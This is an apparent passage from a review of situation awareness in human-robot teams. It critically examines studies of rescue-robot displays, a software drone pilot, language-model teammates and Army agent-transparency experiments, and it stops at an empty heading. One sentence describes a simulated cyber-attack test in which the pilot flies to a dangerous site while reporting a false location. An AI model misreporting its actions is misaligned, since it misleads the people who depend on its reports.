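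Most teams drove their robots by hand throughout. The rules did not reward autonomy, and the researchers suggest that continuous driving may have helped operators build their own picture of the arena. They had seen people lose awareness after long periods of autonomous operation, an example of the out-of-the-loop problem. When a robot got stuck, one team's operator walked to another control station and drove a second robot to where it could view the first.

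### Putting the video or the map first

After the early contests, Yanco and her colleagues recommended giving operators a map, combining sensor data, using fewer windows and providing more spatial information. This left designers to decide what should dominate the screen. Three arrangements were in use by the middle of the decade:

- A video-centred display makes the camera picture the largest element and puts warnings and other data around its edges. The operator sees roughly what a driver would see.
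- A map-centred display gives most of the screen to a map that the robot builds from its sensors, with a figure of the robot in it. The operator can see places that the camera has already passed.
- A combined three-dimensional view draws the map as solid walls around the robot and hangs the camera picture inside it, in the direction the camera is pointing. When the camera turns, the picture swings round with it.

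The combined view should prevent the off-centre camera mistake, because the picture's position on the screen shows which way the camera is pointing. Some designers of such displays drew on James Gibson's theory of affordances, in which the environment already contains the information a person needs to act. On that view, a display should preserve the layout of the place so the operator does not have to piece it together from separate windows.

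Drury and colleagues compared a video-centred display with a combined view, which they classed as map-centred because the map was its most prominent part. Eight people with search-and-rescue experience, aged 25 to 60, used both systems in the NIST arena. Each had 25 minutes to find victims, then five minutes to drive the robot back to a place they had already seen. Nobody had told them they would need to remember the way.

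The participants thought aloud, and the researchers sorted their remarks into five kinds of awareness: location, activities, surroundings, status and overall mission. They checked the remarks for accuracy against the video and the maps. Suppose the robot stops in a doorway because it is in "safe" mode, which halts it before it touches anything. An operator who does not realize the robot has stopped lacks awareness of its activities. One who knows it has stopped but does not see the door frame lacks awareness of its surroundings. One who sees the frame but does not know that safe mode is holding the robot back lacks awareness of its status.

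The results below are percentages of the total number of remarks for each display, which was 100 for the map-centred display and 92 for the video-centred one. A positive remark showed that the operator understood the situation, and a negative remark showed that they did not.

| Awareness of | Map-centred: positive | Map-centred: negative | Video-centred: positive | Video-centred: negative | p-value |
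|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15 | 18 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 0.70 |
| Activities | 6 | 3 | 15.2 | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| Surroundings | 12 | 21 | 29.3 | 23.9 | 0.13 |
| Status | 2 | 6 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 0.28 |
| Overall mission | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 0.91 |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map-centred display was better for awareness of location and status, and the video-centred display for awareness of surroundings and activities. Only the difference in activities was statistically significant, and the usual correction for five comparisons would lower the p-value threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. People made two positive remarks about status with the map-centred display and one with the video-centred display. For location, people using the map-centred display made slightly more positive remarks but also more negative ones. The researchers think this is because people often recognize a place from having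 seen it before, which requires a good picture.

The finding on activities is still plausible. When a robot is stuck, the scene in a large video window stops moving, which is easier to notice than a figure that has stopped on a map.

Each display also created problems. In the combined view, the blue blocks representing walls often covered the video. When the camera turned, the picture appeared at a slant, and participants craned their necks to look at it. Some stopped trusting the map because they had seen the robot drive "through" its blocks. In the video-centred display, operators lost sight of the map whenever they switched to a close-up of the laser readings. This display also drew more negative remarks about status. Neither display helped with the overall mission. One participant admitted becoming so absorbed in driving that he lost track of the victims he was supposed to find.

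These complaints make it hard to say how much of the result was due to the layout. The video-centred robot had lights that operators could switch on in dark areas and a second, rear-facing camera. Operators bumped the rear of that robot less often, which the camera alone would explain. The comparison therefore does not show that placing video inside a map is a bad idea. A version with transparent blocks and a better-lit picture might have done well. Both design groups revised their displays after the tests, and Drury and colleagues expected the two designs to converge.

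Most changes of layout would not prevent the safe-mode errors. One participant insisted that the robot could fit through a hole, and he may well have been right, but he didn't know that safe mode was stopping it. He lacked what Endsley calls agent SA, which a message saying "stopped by safe mode" next to the obstacle would have given him, but no improvement in the picture of the hole could.

### Showing people what the robot believes

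Augmented reality (AR) lays computer graphics over a person's view of the real surroundings, usually through a headset or a phone. It can show the robot's map, or anything else the robot has inferred, within those surroundings, whereas the combined displays put the camera picture inside the map. A rescuer standing outside a room could see the robot's estimate of its contents drawn on the wall. AR suits people working near a robot better than an operator in a distant control room, who has no direct view of the scene for the graphics to overlay.

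*An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviews some earlier attempts to support situation awareness with displays. In one from 2020, a robot compared its current laser scan with an older one and displayed what had changed, so that people did not have to find the difference in a cluttered scene. In another, from 2018, Zolotas and colleagues gave wheelchair users a headset that showed the view behind them and the path their steering would produce. The users had less need to turn their heads but were no more efficient, possibly in part because the headset's narrow field of view limited what they could see. The choice of device is still under study, and *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) compares AR with mobile interfaces for people working with robots.

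A designer also has to decide whether the graphics should inform people or direct them. In 2022, Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes compared descriptive AR guidance, which shows a human teammate what the robot knows, with prescriptive guidance, which recommends an action. Ruan and colleagues report that Tabrez's team recommended combining the two to make the team work more fluently. They also report that the team stressed the need for each kind to balance transparency against flexibility, especially in search and rescue, where little is certain.

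Suppose a robot has partly searched a building and estimates a 40 percent chance of a survivor in the east room and 35 percent in the west room. Descriptive guidance would shade both rooms by probability, while prescriptive guidance would draw an arrow to the east room. The arrow is quicker to follow and needs almost no interpretation, but it doesn't show that the two estimates were close. If the rescuer has just heard knocking from the west, the shading makes it obvious that the west room is now the better choice. With only the arrow, the rescuer has to decide whether to follow it or the knocking without knowing how small the difference was.

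Arrows and shading can therefore be expected to affect awareness and compliance differently. Someone may follow every arrow and learn nothing about the building, which is the passivity that Kaber and Endsley warned about. Shading requires the person to understand the situation before acting. This builds awareness but takes time and effort, and two people may read the same shading differently. A rescuer who ignores an arrow may simply distrust the robot, while one who has seen the shading may have a better reason to go elsewhere.

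High compliance is therefore poor evidence of shared awareness, because the robot and the rescuer can head towards the same room with quite different ideas of what is in it. The difference appears only when the arrow is wrong. Adding the shading to the arrow lets rescuers act quickly when they are in a hurry and check when they have doubts, but it also gives them more to look at. Whether the shading is worth adding probably depends on how good the robot's estimates are. Little is lost by showing the arrow alone if the estimates are nearly always right, but in a collapsed building they often will not be that reliable.

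### Summarizing the scene in a few scores

Raw data can overwhelm an operator who has just returned from another task. Ruan and colleagues tried giving these operators a summary. Their software turns sensor readings into "high-level semantics", their term for judgements about the situation rather than measurements or object labels. For example, when a camera detects a bag and a shoe, the software reports signs of human activity.

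The experiment used three scores, each from 0 to 1. The first measured signs of human activity, based on how personal belongings were distributed. The second measured radiation, and the third measured noise in the robot's laser scanner, which can become bad enough to disable its navigation. A warning sounded when a score rose.

Sixteen university staff and students took part, and the researchers analysed data from 14. They excluded one participant who had "zero trust in any robot system" and never used the autonomous mode, and another who had not followed the instructions. Each participant did two five-minute searches of a mock disaster site, one with the scores and one without. The order was balanced, and the layout differed between searches. The robot followed a planned route by itself, but the participant could take over at any time. One victim could be found from the route by spotting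 belongings, while the other was hidden behind obstacles away from the route. Throughout, participants also judged whether pairs of three-dimensional shapes were identical or mirror images, a task that stood in for other emergencies competing for their attention.

With the scores on screen, participants switched control modes faster when the situation changed (p = 0.040), and reported lower workload (p = 0.007) and more trust in their own awareness (p = 0.031). The researchers call all three effects strong. The scores did not significantly affect accuracy on the shapes, getting the robot back in time, or the number of victims found (p = 0.102). The test statistic for victims found does imply that nobody found fewer with the scores.

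The workload result is the most convincing of the three, but none is firmly established. The researchers tested 12 measures and, because the study was exploratory, did not correct for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.004, which none of the three results reaches. Participants also rated their own awareness, and nobody checked whether they understood the site correctly. If the software mistook rubbish for personal belongings, the human-activity score would make operators more confident while making their understanding of the site less accurate.

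The scores were partly prescriptive in practice, although they look like descriptive guidance because they don't specify an action. The researchers had recommended that participants switch to manual control when the situation changed, for instance when signs of human activity appeared, so a rising score amounted to an instruction to switch. The faster reactions show that participants noticed the cue and acted on it. They may also have understood the scene better, but they could have reacted just as quickly without understanding it.

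The scores may also have changed how people used the robot. Participants who trusted the system less tended to leave the robot in autonomous mode when they had no scores, but preferred to drive when the scores were shown. Ruan and colleagues suggest that people who doubt the robot will take control once they feel they understand its surroundings. This is plausible, but it rests on patterns among 14 people, and the paper's abstract, unlike its discussion, attributes the increase in manual driving to participants with higher trust.

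The sound could also explain some of the quicker switching, because it played only in the condition with scores. It was meant to speed up reactions, but some participants waited for the three-second warning to finish before they took control. Ruan and colleagues suggest making the joystick vibrate instead.

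## A drone crew with a software pilot

A machine can also keep people informed by sending them messages, as a human colleague would. Nancy Cooke's group at the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute in Arizona studied this by giving software one of the three roles in a simulated drone crew. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) reports the results to the US Office of Naval Research, which funded the work. The group mainly studied the crew's messages because it holds that a team's awareness lies in its interaction.

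The crew has 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as it can. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot controls the drone's heading, speed and altitude, and the photographer sets the camera. They communicate only by text. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer tells the other two whether the picture was good.

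### How the software read and wrote messages

The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot in ACT-R, a system that psychologists use to simulate human memory and thought. The pilot had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

Suppose the navigator writes that the next waypoint is TKE, a target with an airspeed restriction of 50 to 200. One component analyses the grammar and works out what each phrase refers to. The result updates a "situation model", a running record of the flight and the task, which guides the component that flies the drone. *Synthetic Teammate* describes a further component that generates messages to the human crew. The software also had to determine whether a message was necessary.

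The software could handle some misspelt and ungrammatical text, but not enough for ordinary chat. After trial runs, the researchers gave the navigators and photographers templates to follow. In the instructions, the researchers warned that the software would probably not recognize "haere" as the waypoint H-area, because it looks too much like "here".

The instructions also told navigators to put everything about a waypoint in one message. Suppose the navigator announces an exit waypoint called SEL, and the photographer then asks for an altitude above 3,000 feet but means it for the current target. The software pilot may apply the request to SEL. A human pilot could make the same mistake, and the photographer can prevent it by naming the waypoint.

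### Three kinds of crew

The main experiment compared three kinds of crew, with ten crews of each kind. In the first, all three members were recruits, mostly new to the task. In the second, the software was the pilot. In the third, the pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script for asking for and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions, the first four with 11 to 13 targets and the last with 20. The comparison also appeared as a journal article, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018).

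The mission score starts at 1,000 and falls with missed targets, a low rate of good photographs, and time spent in warning or alarm states. Target efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target. It loses a point for every second the drone spends within the target's radius, and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph.

| Average | All recruits | Software pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
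| Mission score | 249 | 293 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 765 | 608 | 854 |
| Target efficiency | 866 | 820 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork (1 to 5) | 2.26 | 2.25 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 19.3 | 14.9 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries about others' status, first to last mission | 14.2 to 7.4 | 5.5 to 5.8 | 17.9 to 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The software crews' mission scores did not differ significantly from those of the all-recruit crews (p = 0.178), but the software crews handled individual targets less efficiently. Cooke and colleagues describe this as performance comparable to all-human crews under normal conditions, which is a little generous. In four of the software crews' 50 missions, the pilot stopped interacting with its teammates even when they wrote to it correctly. The researchers treated those mission scores as missing and estimated them statistically. This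 is reasonable for studying teamwork, but a real crew would have had to fly those missions with an unresponsive pilot.

The software flew well with simple programs as partners, averaging 889 over 120 test runs, compared with the recruits' 765. With human teammates, its score fell to 608 and varied far more than the recruits' scores. Its flying ability was therefore probably not the main limitation.

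### Measuring awareness with obstacles

To measure team SA, the researchers introduced unexpected obstacles, which they called "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission. A crew scored 1 if it overcame the obstacle and 0 if it did not. The method comes from *Measuring team situation awareness in decentralized command and control environments*, earlier work on military teams by Gorman, Cooke and Winner. In their approach, a team is aware of a critical change only if the people who need to act notice it and respond in time. Researchers using this method do not freeze the simulation or ask participants what they know.

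The crews with an experimenter as pilot did best. Their odds of overcoming an obstacle were about 4.2 times those of the all-recruit crews and about seven times those of the software crews. These are ratios of odds, not probabilities. For example, if the experimenter crews had overcome 80 percent of their obstacles, the recruits would have overcome about 49 percent and the software crews about 37 percent. The difference between the recruits and the software crews was not statistically significant.

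The measure is hard to fake, since a crew has to do something about the obstacle, but it does not show what each crew member knew. A crew may fail because the navigator never noticed the new target, the navigator's message was unclear, or the pilot understood the message but flew badly. SAGAT or SPAM would help separate these causes. The obstacle score also overlaps with performance, because a crew that misses a new target both fails the obstacle and loses a photograph. Some obstacles did not work. In an earlier experiment, the researchers cut communication between crew members for a while, but the crews mostly didn't notice, because delays are normal in text chat.

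### Telling and asking

Cooke and colleagues attribute the results partly to how crew members shared information. Pushing means sending information before anyone asks for it, as when a pilot reports the drone's altitude to the photographer. Pulling means asking for it, as a driverless Waymo taxi does when it sends a question to a remote assistant. Pushing is usually quicker, but the sender has to anticipate what the recipient needs.

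They conclude that the software crews pulled more than they pushed. This is hard to reconcile with their averages, in which the software crews sent 14.9 status updates (a form of pushing) and made fewer than six inquiries (a form of pulling). *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019), the group's later summary, repeats the conclusion but adds that the all-human crews did more of both. It seems safer to say that the software crews exchanged less information than the all-human crews and repeated requests more often. They also asked about as many questions in the last mission as in the first, while the human crews asked fewer as they gained experience.

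In the 2019 summary, crews that pushed more information had better team SA and performance. This is a correlation, since nobody instructed some crews to push and others not to. A crew that is handling its work well also has more time to send updates. The experimenters were also better pilots, which probably accounts for some of their crews' advantage.

Pulling can still help, because a good question can prompt a teammate to share something that would otherwise come too late. The experimenter crews made the most inquiries, and the experimenter's script consisted largely of well-timed questions.

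The group also measured how often each crew repeated the same pattern of who was writing and who was silent. The software crews were the most rigid and the all-recruit crews the most erratic, with the experimenter crews in between. In the software crew that the summary uses as its example, much of the regularity came from periods when all three members were silent, so a regular pattern does not prove that a crew is coordinating well.

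### The same exchange, pushed and pulled

Suppose the drone is at 2,500 feet and will reach H-area in 90 seconds. The camera needs an altitude above 3,000 feet, and the climb will take 40 seconds. Assume each message takes 10 seconds to reach its reader, close to the 10.5-second average that Cooke and colleagues measured for text chat in another experiment.

If the pilot pushes information, it reports its altitude and arrival time at once, without being asked. The photographer reads the report 80 seconds before the drone arrives, sees that the drone is too low, and asks for a climb. The pilot gets the request with 70 seconds left, and the drone is high enough with 30 seconds left.

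Now suppose the pilot has the same figures but only answers questions. The photographer is still checking the last picture and doesn't ask about the altitude until 60 seconds before arrival. The question reaches the pilot with 50 seconds left, the answer reaches the photographer with 40, and the request to climb reaches the pilot with 30. The drone reaches H-area 10 seconds before it is high enough, so the crew has to wait to take the picture or come back for it.

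Only 10 of the 40 seconds lost come from the extra message. The other 30 are lost because the photographer didn't realize sooner that there was something to ask. If given an SA probe 70 seconds before arrival, the photographer would know the altitude only in the first version. Thirty-five seconds before arrival, the photographer would know it in both versions, but in the second the drone would no longer have time to climb.

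The loss is greater when something unexpected happens. If the navigator adds a new target and the pilot turns towards it without telling the photographer, the photographer will keep preparing for H-area and have no reason to ask. A teammate that only answers questions is least useful when the other person's understanding of the situation is wrong but seems complete.

The real software pilot was not quite this passive, since it could also start an exchange. According to the 2019 summary, it could track its own information needs but could not track its teammates' needs in time, especially in new conditions. To send the altitude unprompted at the right moment, it would have needed to represent the photographer's task as well as its own.

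### Was limited language to blame?

The limited language clearly mattered, because people had to write unnaturally and an ambiguous message could make the software malfunction. People may have repeated some requests simply to get the software to process them.

Two other experiments suggest that language was only part of the problem. In the first, all 20 crews had human pilots, but the researchers told half of the crews that their pilot was software. These crews liked their pilot more and reported lower workload by the last mission. They also made more suggestions (696 versus 511), although the overall difference was not statistically significant. Mission scores were almost the same. According to the 2019 summary, these crews also planned less and handled targets less efficiently, even though their pilots could read and write ordinary English. Believing that a teammate is a machine may therefore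 be enough to change how people work with it. The evidence is weak because 90 percent of the navigators and photographers in these crews later said they had suspected that the pilot was human, though Cooke and colleagues point out that the question they asked was leading.

In the other experiment, an experimenter imitated the software's restricted vocabulary for 20 crews over ten missions. The crews still learned to push more information and pull less, and their performance improved. Limited language does not seem to prevent a crew from developing better habits, at least when a person is sending the messages.

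This experiment also tested failures of the pilot itself. Over time the crews overcame more of the display failures, but fewer of the failures in which the pilot misunderstood or failed to anticipate something. They did badly in a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a dangerous site while reporting that it was somewhere else. Someone had to check the pilot's messages against the map or the flight data. Pushing more information would not have helped, because the information was false.

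### Language-model teammates

Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have largely solved the problem of reading ordinary text, so a navigator would hardly need a template today. But fluent agents can still leave people uninformed. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for testing language-model agents that work with people, examined 150 records of real collaborations and found communication failures in 65 percent and failures of situational awareness in 40 percent. Sometimes the agent carried on with the task without telling the user how far it had got, or gave no estimate of when it would finish. Newer models may do better, but these failures closely resemble those of the software pilot.

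Two studies from 2025 do not show the silence of the software crews as clearly. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) found in field experiments that teams of one person and an AI agent sent more messages than human teams and edited their joint work less. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that in a simulated control task, the AI agent communicated more than its human teammates, but the teams as a whole communicated less than all-human teams. The researchers think this may have lowered performance. Neither result shows whether the right person got the right fact in time, since an agent that sends many messages could still leave out an altitude that a teammate needs.

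Some research supports agents that volunteer information. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025), a review, cites research in which coordination improved when AI systems gave updates and clarified their intentions. Immediate responses did less to make people see the AI as an effective teammate, which fits the drone results.

Volunteering advice is riskier than volunteering facts. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) found that guidance from a language model helped people rescue more victims per step, but not more in total. Experts seemed to keep checking the scene themselves, while novices relied more on the guidance, which may have reduced their awareness. People may also resent unrequested help. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) asked people to imagine ChatGPT interrupting their work with an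 offer to take over part of it, and warns that such help can backfire. Telling the photographer that the drone is at 2,500 feet is less intrusive than offering to do the photographer's job.

None of these studies made a language model the drone pilot and tested the crew with obstacles, so they do not directly replicate the original finding. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) comes closer to comparing pushing with pulling. People sorting emails or images either could request the AI's help a limited number of times or received it when a learned policy determined that they needed it. When the policy withheld help, the screen displayed a message that no assistance was required. The drone crews had no such message, so a photographer who heard nothing from the pilot could not tell whether all was well or the software had stopped working.

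People also have to decide what to tell the agent. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), an interview study at a large technology company, found that people gave AI systems long "context dumps" at the start of a job, much as the drone's navigators had to put everything about a waypoint into one message. One participant disliked how final this felt and wanted to adjust the plan as results came in. A complete first message gives the agent a good understanding of the situation at the start, but somebody still has to send a correction when a new target appears.

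## The US Army experiments on showing an agent's plan, reasoning and predictions

An operator who has to accept or reject an agent's plan needs to know what the agent took into account, because the agent may have missed something the operator knows. Even a timely message may not include enough of this information. From 2014, the US Army Research Laboratory and its university partners studied how much of it to show on screen.

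### The SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the model behind most of the experiments. The model sorts the information an agent can show into three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered, such as fuel or terrain. Level 3 is its predicted outcomes, the plan's likelihood of success, and the uncertainty in those forecasts.

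The model borrows its three-part structure from Endsley but applies it to what a display contains rather than what a person knows. An operator can therefore have all three levels on the screen without reading any of them. Endsley's levels also build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

The researchers also drew on studies of trust. Their aim was "calibrated" trust, which means accepting the agent's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They didn't expect trust to rise with transparency, because a person who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. They did expect workload to rise, because operators would have more information to read.

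The original model covers only what the agent shows the operator. Chen's group later extended it to two-way communication, so that the operator can also give the agent facts it lacks or add and remove constraints on its plan. Lyons had proposed something similar in 2013. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) explains that Lyons wanted a robot to communicate its understanding of the human as well as of the task, including who is responsible for what and whether the person seems tired or distressed. Bhaskara's review, for Australia's defence research agency, covers most of the early experiments.

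### One decision at three levels

Suppose a harbour operator has a camera drone that flies at 90 kilometres an hour and an uncrewed patrol boat that travels at 36. A lookout reports a suspicious boat nine kilometres offshore, and the planning software recommends one of two plans. The operator has just received a weather message saying that thick fog will cover that stretch of water until noon, but the software does not have this message.

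| SAT level | Text on the screen |
|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Plan A (recommended): send the drone to the boat. Plan B: send the patrol boat. Both vehicles are ready. |
| 2. Reasoning | The drone is faster. The patrol boat has radar and a loudspeaker. Speed counts for more than sensors in this ranking. |
| 3. Predictions and uncertainty | The drone should arrive in 6 minutes and the patrol boat in 15. It is uncertain how thick the fog is near the boat. Plan A assumes that the drone's camera can see through it. |

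With only the first row, the operator might reject the plan because of the fog, but would have to guess whether the software had already allowed for it. The second row shows that speed decided the ranking. This gives the operator a reason to ask whether speed is what matters here, but the row doesn't mention the weather. The third row contains an assumption that the weather message contradicts. The operator can see that the drone would arrive first and find nothing, so they send the patrol boat.

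If someone had to reach the boat within ten minutes, the operator could decide from the plan and the two arrival times alone, and the second row would only slow the operator down. Chen and colleagues would leave out the reasoning in this case.

Overriding the plan does not correct the software's wrong assumption about the weather. If a second boat appears nearby ten minutes later, the software will recommend the drone again. With two-way transparency, the operator could enter the fog report, and the software would rank the patrol boat first and show that the weather had changed the ranking. The operator and the software would have the same information about the fog only after this exchange.

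### Whether operators used the advice correctly

An operator can accept or reject an agent's recommendation, whether it is good or bad. A display that simply makes operators more willing to accept recommendations would lead them to accept more bad ones as well as more good ones, so an experiment needs an agent that is sometimes wrong to reveal this.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) describes an experiment by Mercado and colleagues for IMPACT, a US Defense Department project in which one operator supervises several kinds of unmanned vehicle. Each participant did three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. For each mission, the agent recommended a plan and offered a second choice. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because the agent had not accounted for outside information such as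 the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of them relevant, which could give them information the agent lacked.

The basic display gave only the plans. The next added the agent's reasoning about speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour. The fullest display also marked what was uncertain, with see-through wedges and vehicle icons and a line of text such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". Bhaskara gives the results, from which the figures for the basic display follow by subtraction:

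| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five missions out of eight. At these rates, people would make about 5.5 correct decisions with the basic display, 6.4 with the reasoning added and 6.9 with the uncertainty added too. People who saw only the plans therefore did little better than if they had always agreed with the agent. Adding the reasoning helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Adding the uncertainty did not significantly change how often they accepted good advice, but they caught many more of the agent's mistakes. They took no longer to decide, and neither ratings nor objective measures showed an increase in workload.

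This is the strongest result in the programme, but the task favoured the displays. The reasoning on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants also had only two plans to choose from, so rejecting the bad one left only one alternative. The test therefore could not produce another outcome that Chen and colleagues list, in which the operator overrides a bad plan and replaces it with another bad one.

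Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, tested three versions of a revised interface, and even the simplest included the agent's reasoning. The second version added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first. The third added the agent's uncertainties and the assumptions it made to handle them. For example, it could show that the length of a search was uncertain and that the plan assumed the missing man would be found quickly. Participants accepted good advice most often with the third version and least often with the first. Bhaskara notes that the paper did not report whether these differences were statistically significant, so they support Mercado's findings only weakly.

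The RoboLeader studies found that more information could make decisions worse. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had participants supervise a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated environment while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Participants also had to answer messages from their command and watch for threats. RoboLeader's simplest message only recommended a route change. A more detailed message added the reason, such as dense fog in the area, and the most detailed also included how old the report was, such as one hour.

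In the first experiment, participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the recommendation. Participants who also saw the age of the report accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than those who saw only the reason, and did not differ significantly from those who saw no reason. Participants wrongly rejected good suggestions at about the same rate with all three messages.

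Although the time of report was accurate and relevant, showing it probably did harm because it gave operators a reason to doubt the information without helping them check it. An operator who reads that the fog report is an hour old knows that the fog may have lifted but has no way to find out. With a convoy to watch and messages to answer, it is easiest to let the agent decide. In Mercado's experiment, by contrast, participants had messages that could answer some of their questions. Nobody compared the two situations directly, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits Wright and colleagues' view that the extra item created ambiguity.

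Their second experiment gave participants information about the suggested route as well as the one they were on. Access to the agent's reasoning then had little effect on how readily they accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. If a map already shows what is wrong with each road, the agent's reason for preferring one of them probably adds little. This suggests that designers should show the agent's reasoning when operators cannot check the facts for themselves, although comparing two experiments is weaker evidence than varying both the route information and the access to reasoning in a single experiment.

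An earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues in 2015 also found a limit to the benefit of showing more information. Participants planned routes for a simulated squad of soldiers with a robot, trying to save fuel and battery power. Those who had only basic information used the most fuel, but those who saw both reasoning and predictions used more than those who saw reasoning without predictions. There were no such differences in battery use.

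### Whether operators understood more

The decision results do not show that participants understood the situation better. A participant could score well by learning to reject any plan that came with a fog warning, without knowing why the fog mattered. Only one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed reported a measure of situation awareness, which is a considerable gap for a model named after it.

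The best direct evidence comes from the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot meant to accompany soldiers on foot. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups of 15. Each student watched a simulated robot follow a set path through six scenarios and answered questions along the way that tested their situation awareness. The first group saw green, yellow or red icons for the state of the robot's battery, mechanical parts, perception and communications. The second group also saw zones on the map where the robot might meet shelling, bad terrain or jamming, or might get help. The third group saw these zones with their uncertainty, and a forecast of the robot's state at the end of the route.

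The table gives the average percentage of correct answers to seven of the eight probes.

| SA probe | Status only | With zones | With forecasts and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are green? | 92 | 86 | 87 |
| Which resources fell last? | 79 | 87 | 76 |
| Which resource is of least concern? | 82 | 78 | 77 |
| When did the status last change? | 60 | 63 | 64 |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61 | 88 | 89 |
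| Which hazard did the robot last cross? | 37 | 79 | 81 |
| Why did the resources fall? | 31 | 86 | 79 |

The groups averaged 78.2, 78.4 and 76.0 percent on the first four questions, which every group could answer from its display. They differed significantly on a joint statistical test (p = 0.014), but no two displays differed significantly in follow-up comparisons. When Boyce and colleagues compared only the groups with zones, on six questions, the scores were almost the same (p = 0.978).

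The groups differed greatly on the last three questions, but the students who saw only the status icons had no information about hazards. Their correct answer would have been "I don't know", and the researchers dropped these questions from the three-way comparison as unfair. The differences show that people could report a cause when the screen displayed it. This is useful, because a soldier who knows that rough ground is wearing out the robot can steer it elsewhere. But it does not show that the additional information improved anyone's understanding of the rest of the situation.

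The students in the third group made little use of the features unique to their display. When asked which parts of the screen they had found useful, 12 of the 15 named the current status icons, and none named the forecasts or the uncertainty markings.

Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) got a better result in a later version of the experiment. They compared four displays, pausing the simulation whenever the robot met an obstacle to ask participants SAGAT-style questions about its status, its reasoning and the outcomes it predicted. Bhaskara reports that knowledge of the robot's status did not differ between displays. Participants who saw status, reasoning and predictions understood the reasoning better than those who saw only status and reasoning, and they projected outcomes better than either group that saw no predictions. Participants who also saw uncertainty information did not differ significantly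 from any other group.

Bhaskara takes this as support for the view that too much information can overwhelm people. The evidence for that is weak, since the fullest display was not significantly worse than the one without uncertainty. Curiously, showing the robot's reasoning did not by itself improve people's answers to questions about it. A prediction may have made the reasons easier to understand by showing what they led to, though one experiment cannot establish this.

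Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2016) summarise the programme more confidently in *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency*, writing that as transparency increased, "so did overall human-agent team performance". This fits the IMPACT experiments reasonably well, but not the convoy study, where performance rose and then fell. It also leaves out the early squad-member study, in which people had nothing to decide and so no performance to improve. Boyce and colleagues treat the squad-member study as little more than a pilot because of its size. With 15 people per display, it could reliably have detected only a very large difference, of around one standard deviation, so it hardly supports the claim that transparency improves awareness, though it does not refute it either. Their abstract nevertheless ends by saying that the work demonstrates the displays' potential to improve soldiers' trust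 and awareness.

### Trust moved separately

Mercado's participants rated the agent's choices as more trustworthy with the fullest display than with the basic one. The agent was wrong three times in eight in every block, so its reliability didn't justify the higher rating. The increase was harmless here because participants also rejected more of the agent's mistakes, but it would have been dangerous if they hadn't.

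In the convoy study, participants who saw RoboLeader's reasons but not the age of the report accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, yet they trusted the system least and rated it less usable than the other groups did. Participants who saw both trusted it most but were more easily misled. People may dislike a display because it makes them notice problems, so a manufacturer that chose its interface by customer satisfaction could choose the wrong one.

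In the squad-member study, trust rose during the session only in the group that saw the zones, from 57.2 to 60.7 on one questionnaire. The difference in trend between groups was just significant (p = 0.045), but direct comparisons of the displays were not, and a second trust questionnaire showed no significant effect (p = 0.677). *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (2015), a conference paper that seems to describe the same experiment, reported simply that participants who received more information had higher trust, and concluded that the displays were effective for calibrating it. A passive viewing task cannot show that trust is calibrated, because researchers need to see what people do when the agent is right and when it is wrong.

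The group's paper *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarizes two further studies in which trust rose with transparency only up to a point, and showing uncertainty did not raise it further. By Chen and colleagues' original reasoning, this is not a failure, because a display showing that the agent is uncertain how thick the fog is gives the operator a reason for caution.

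### How to show that a plan is uncertain

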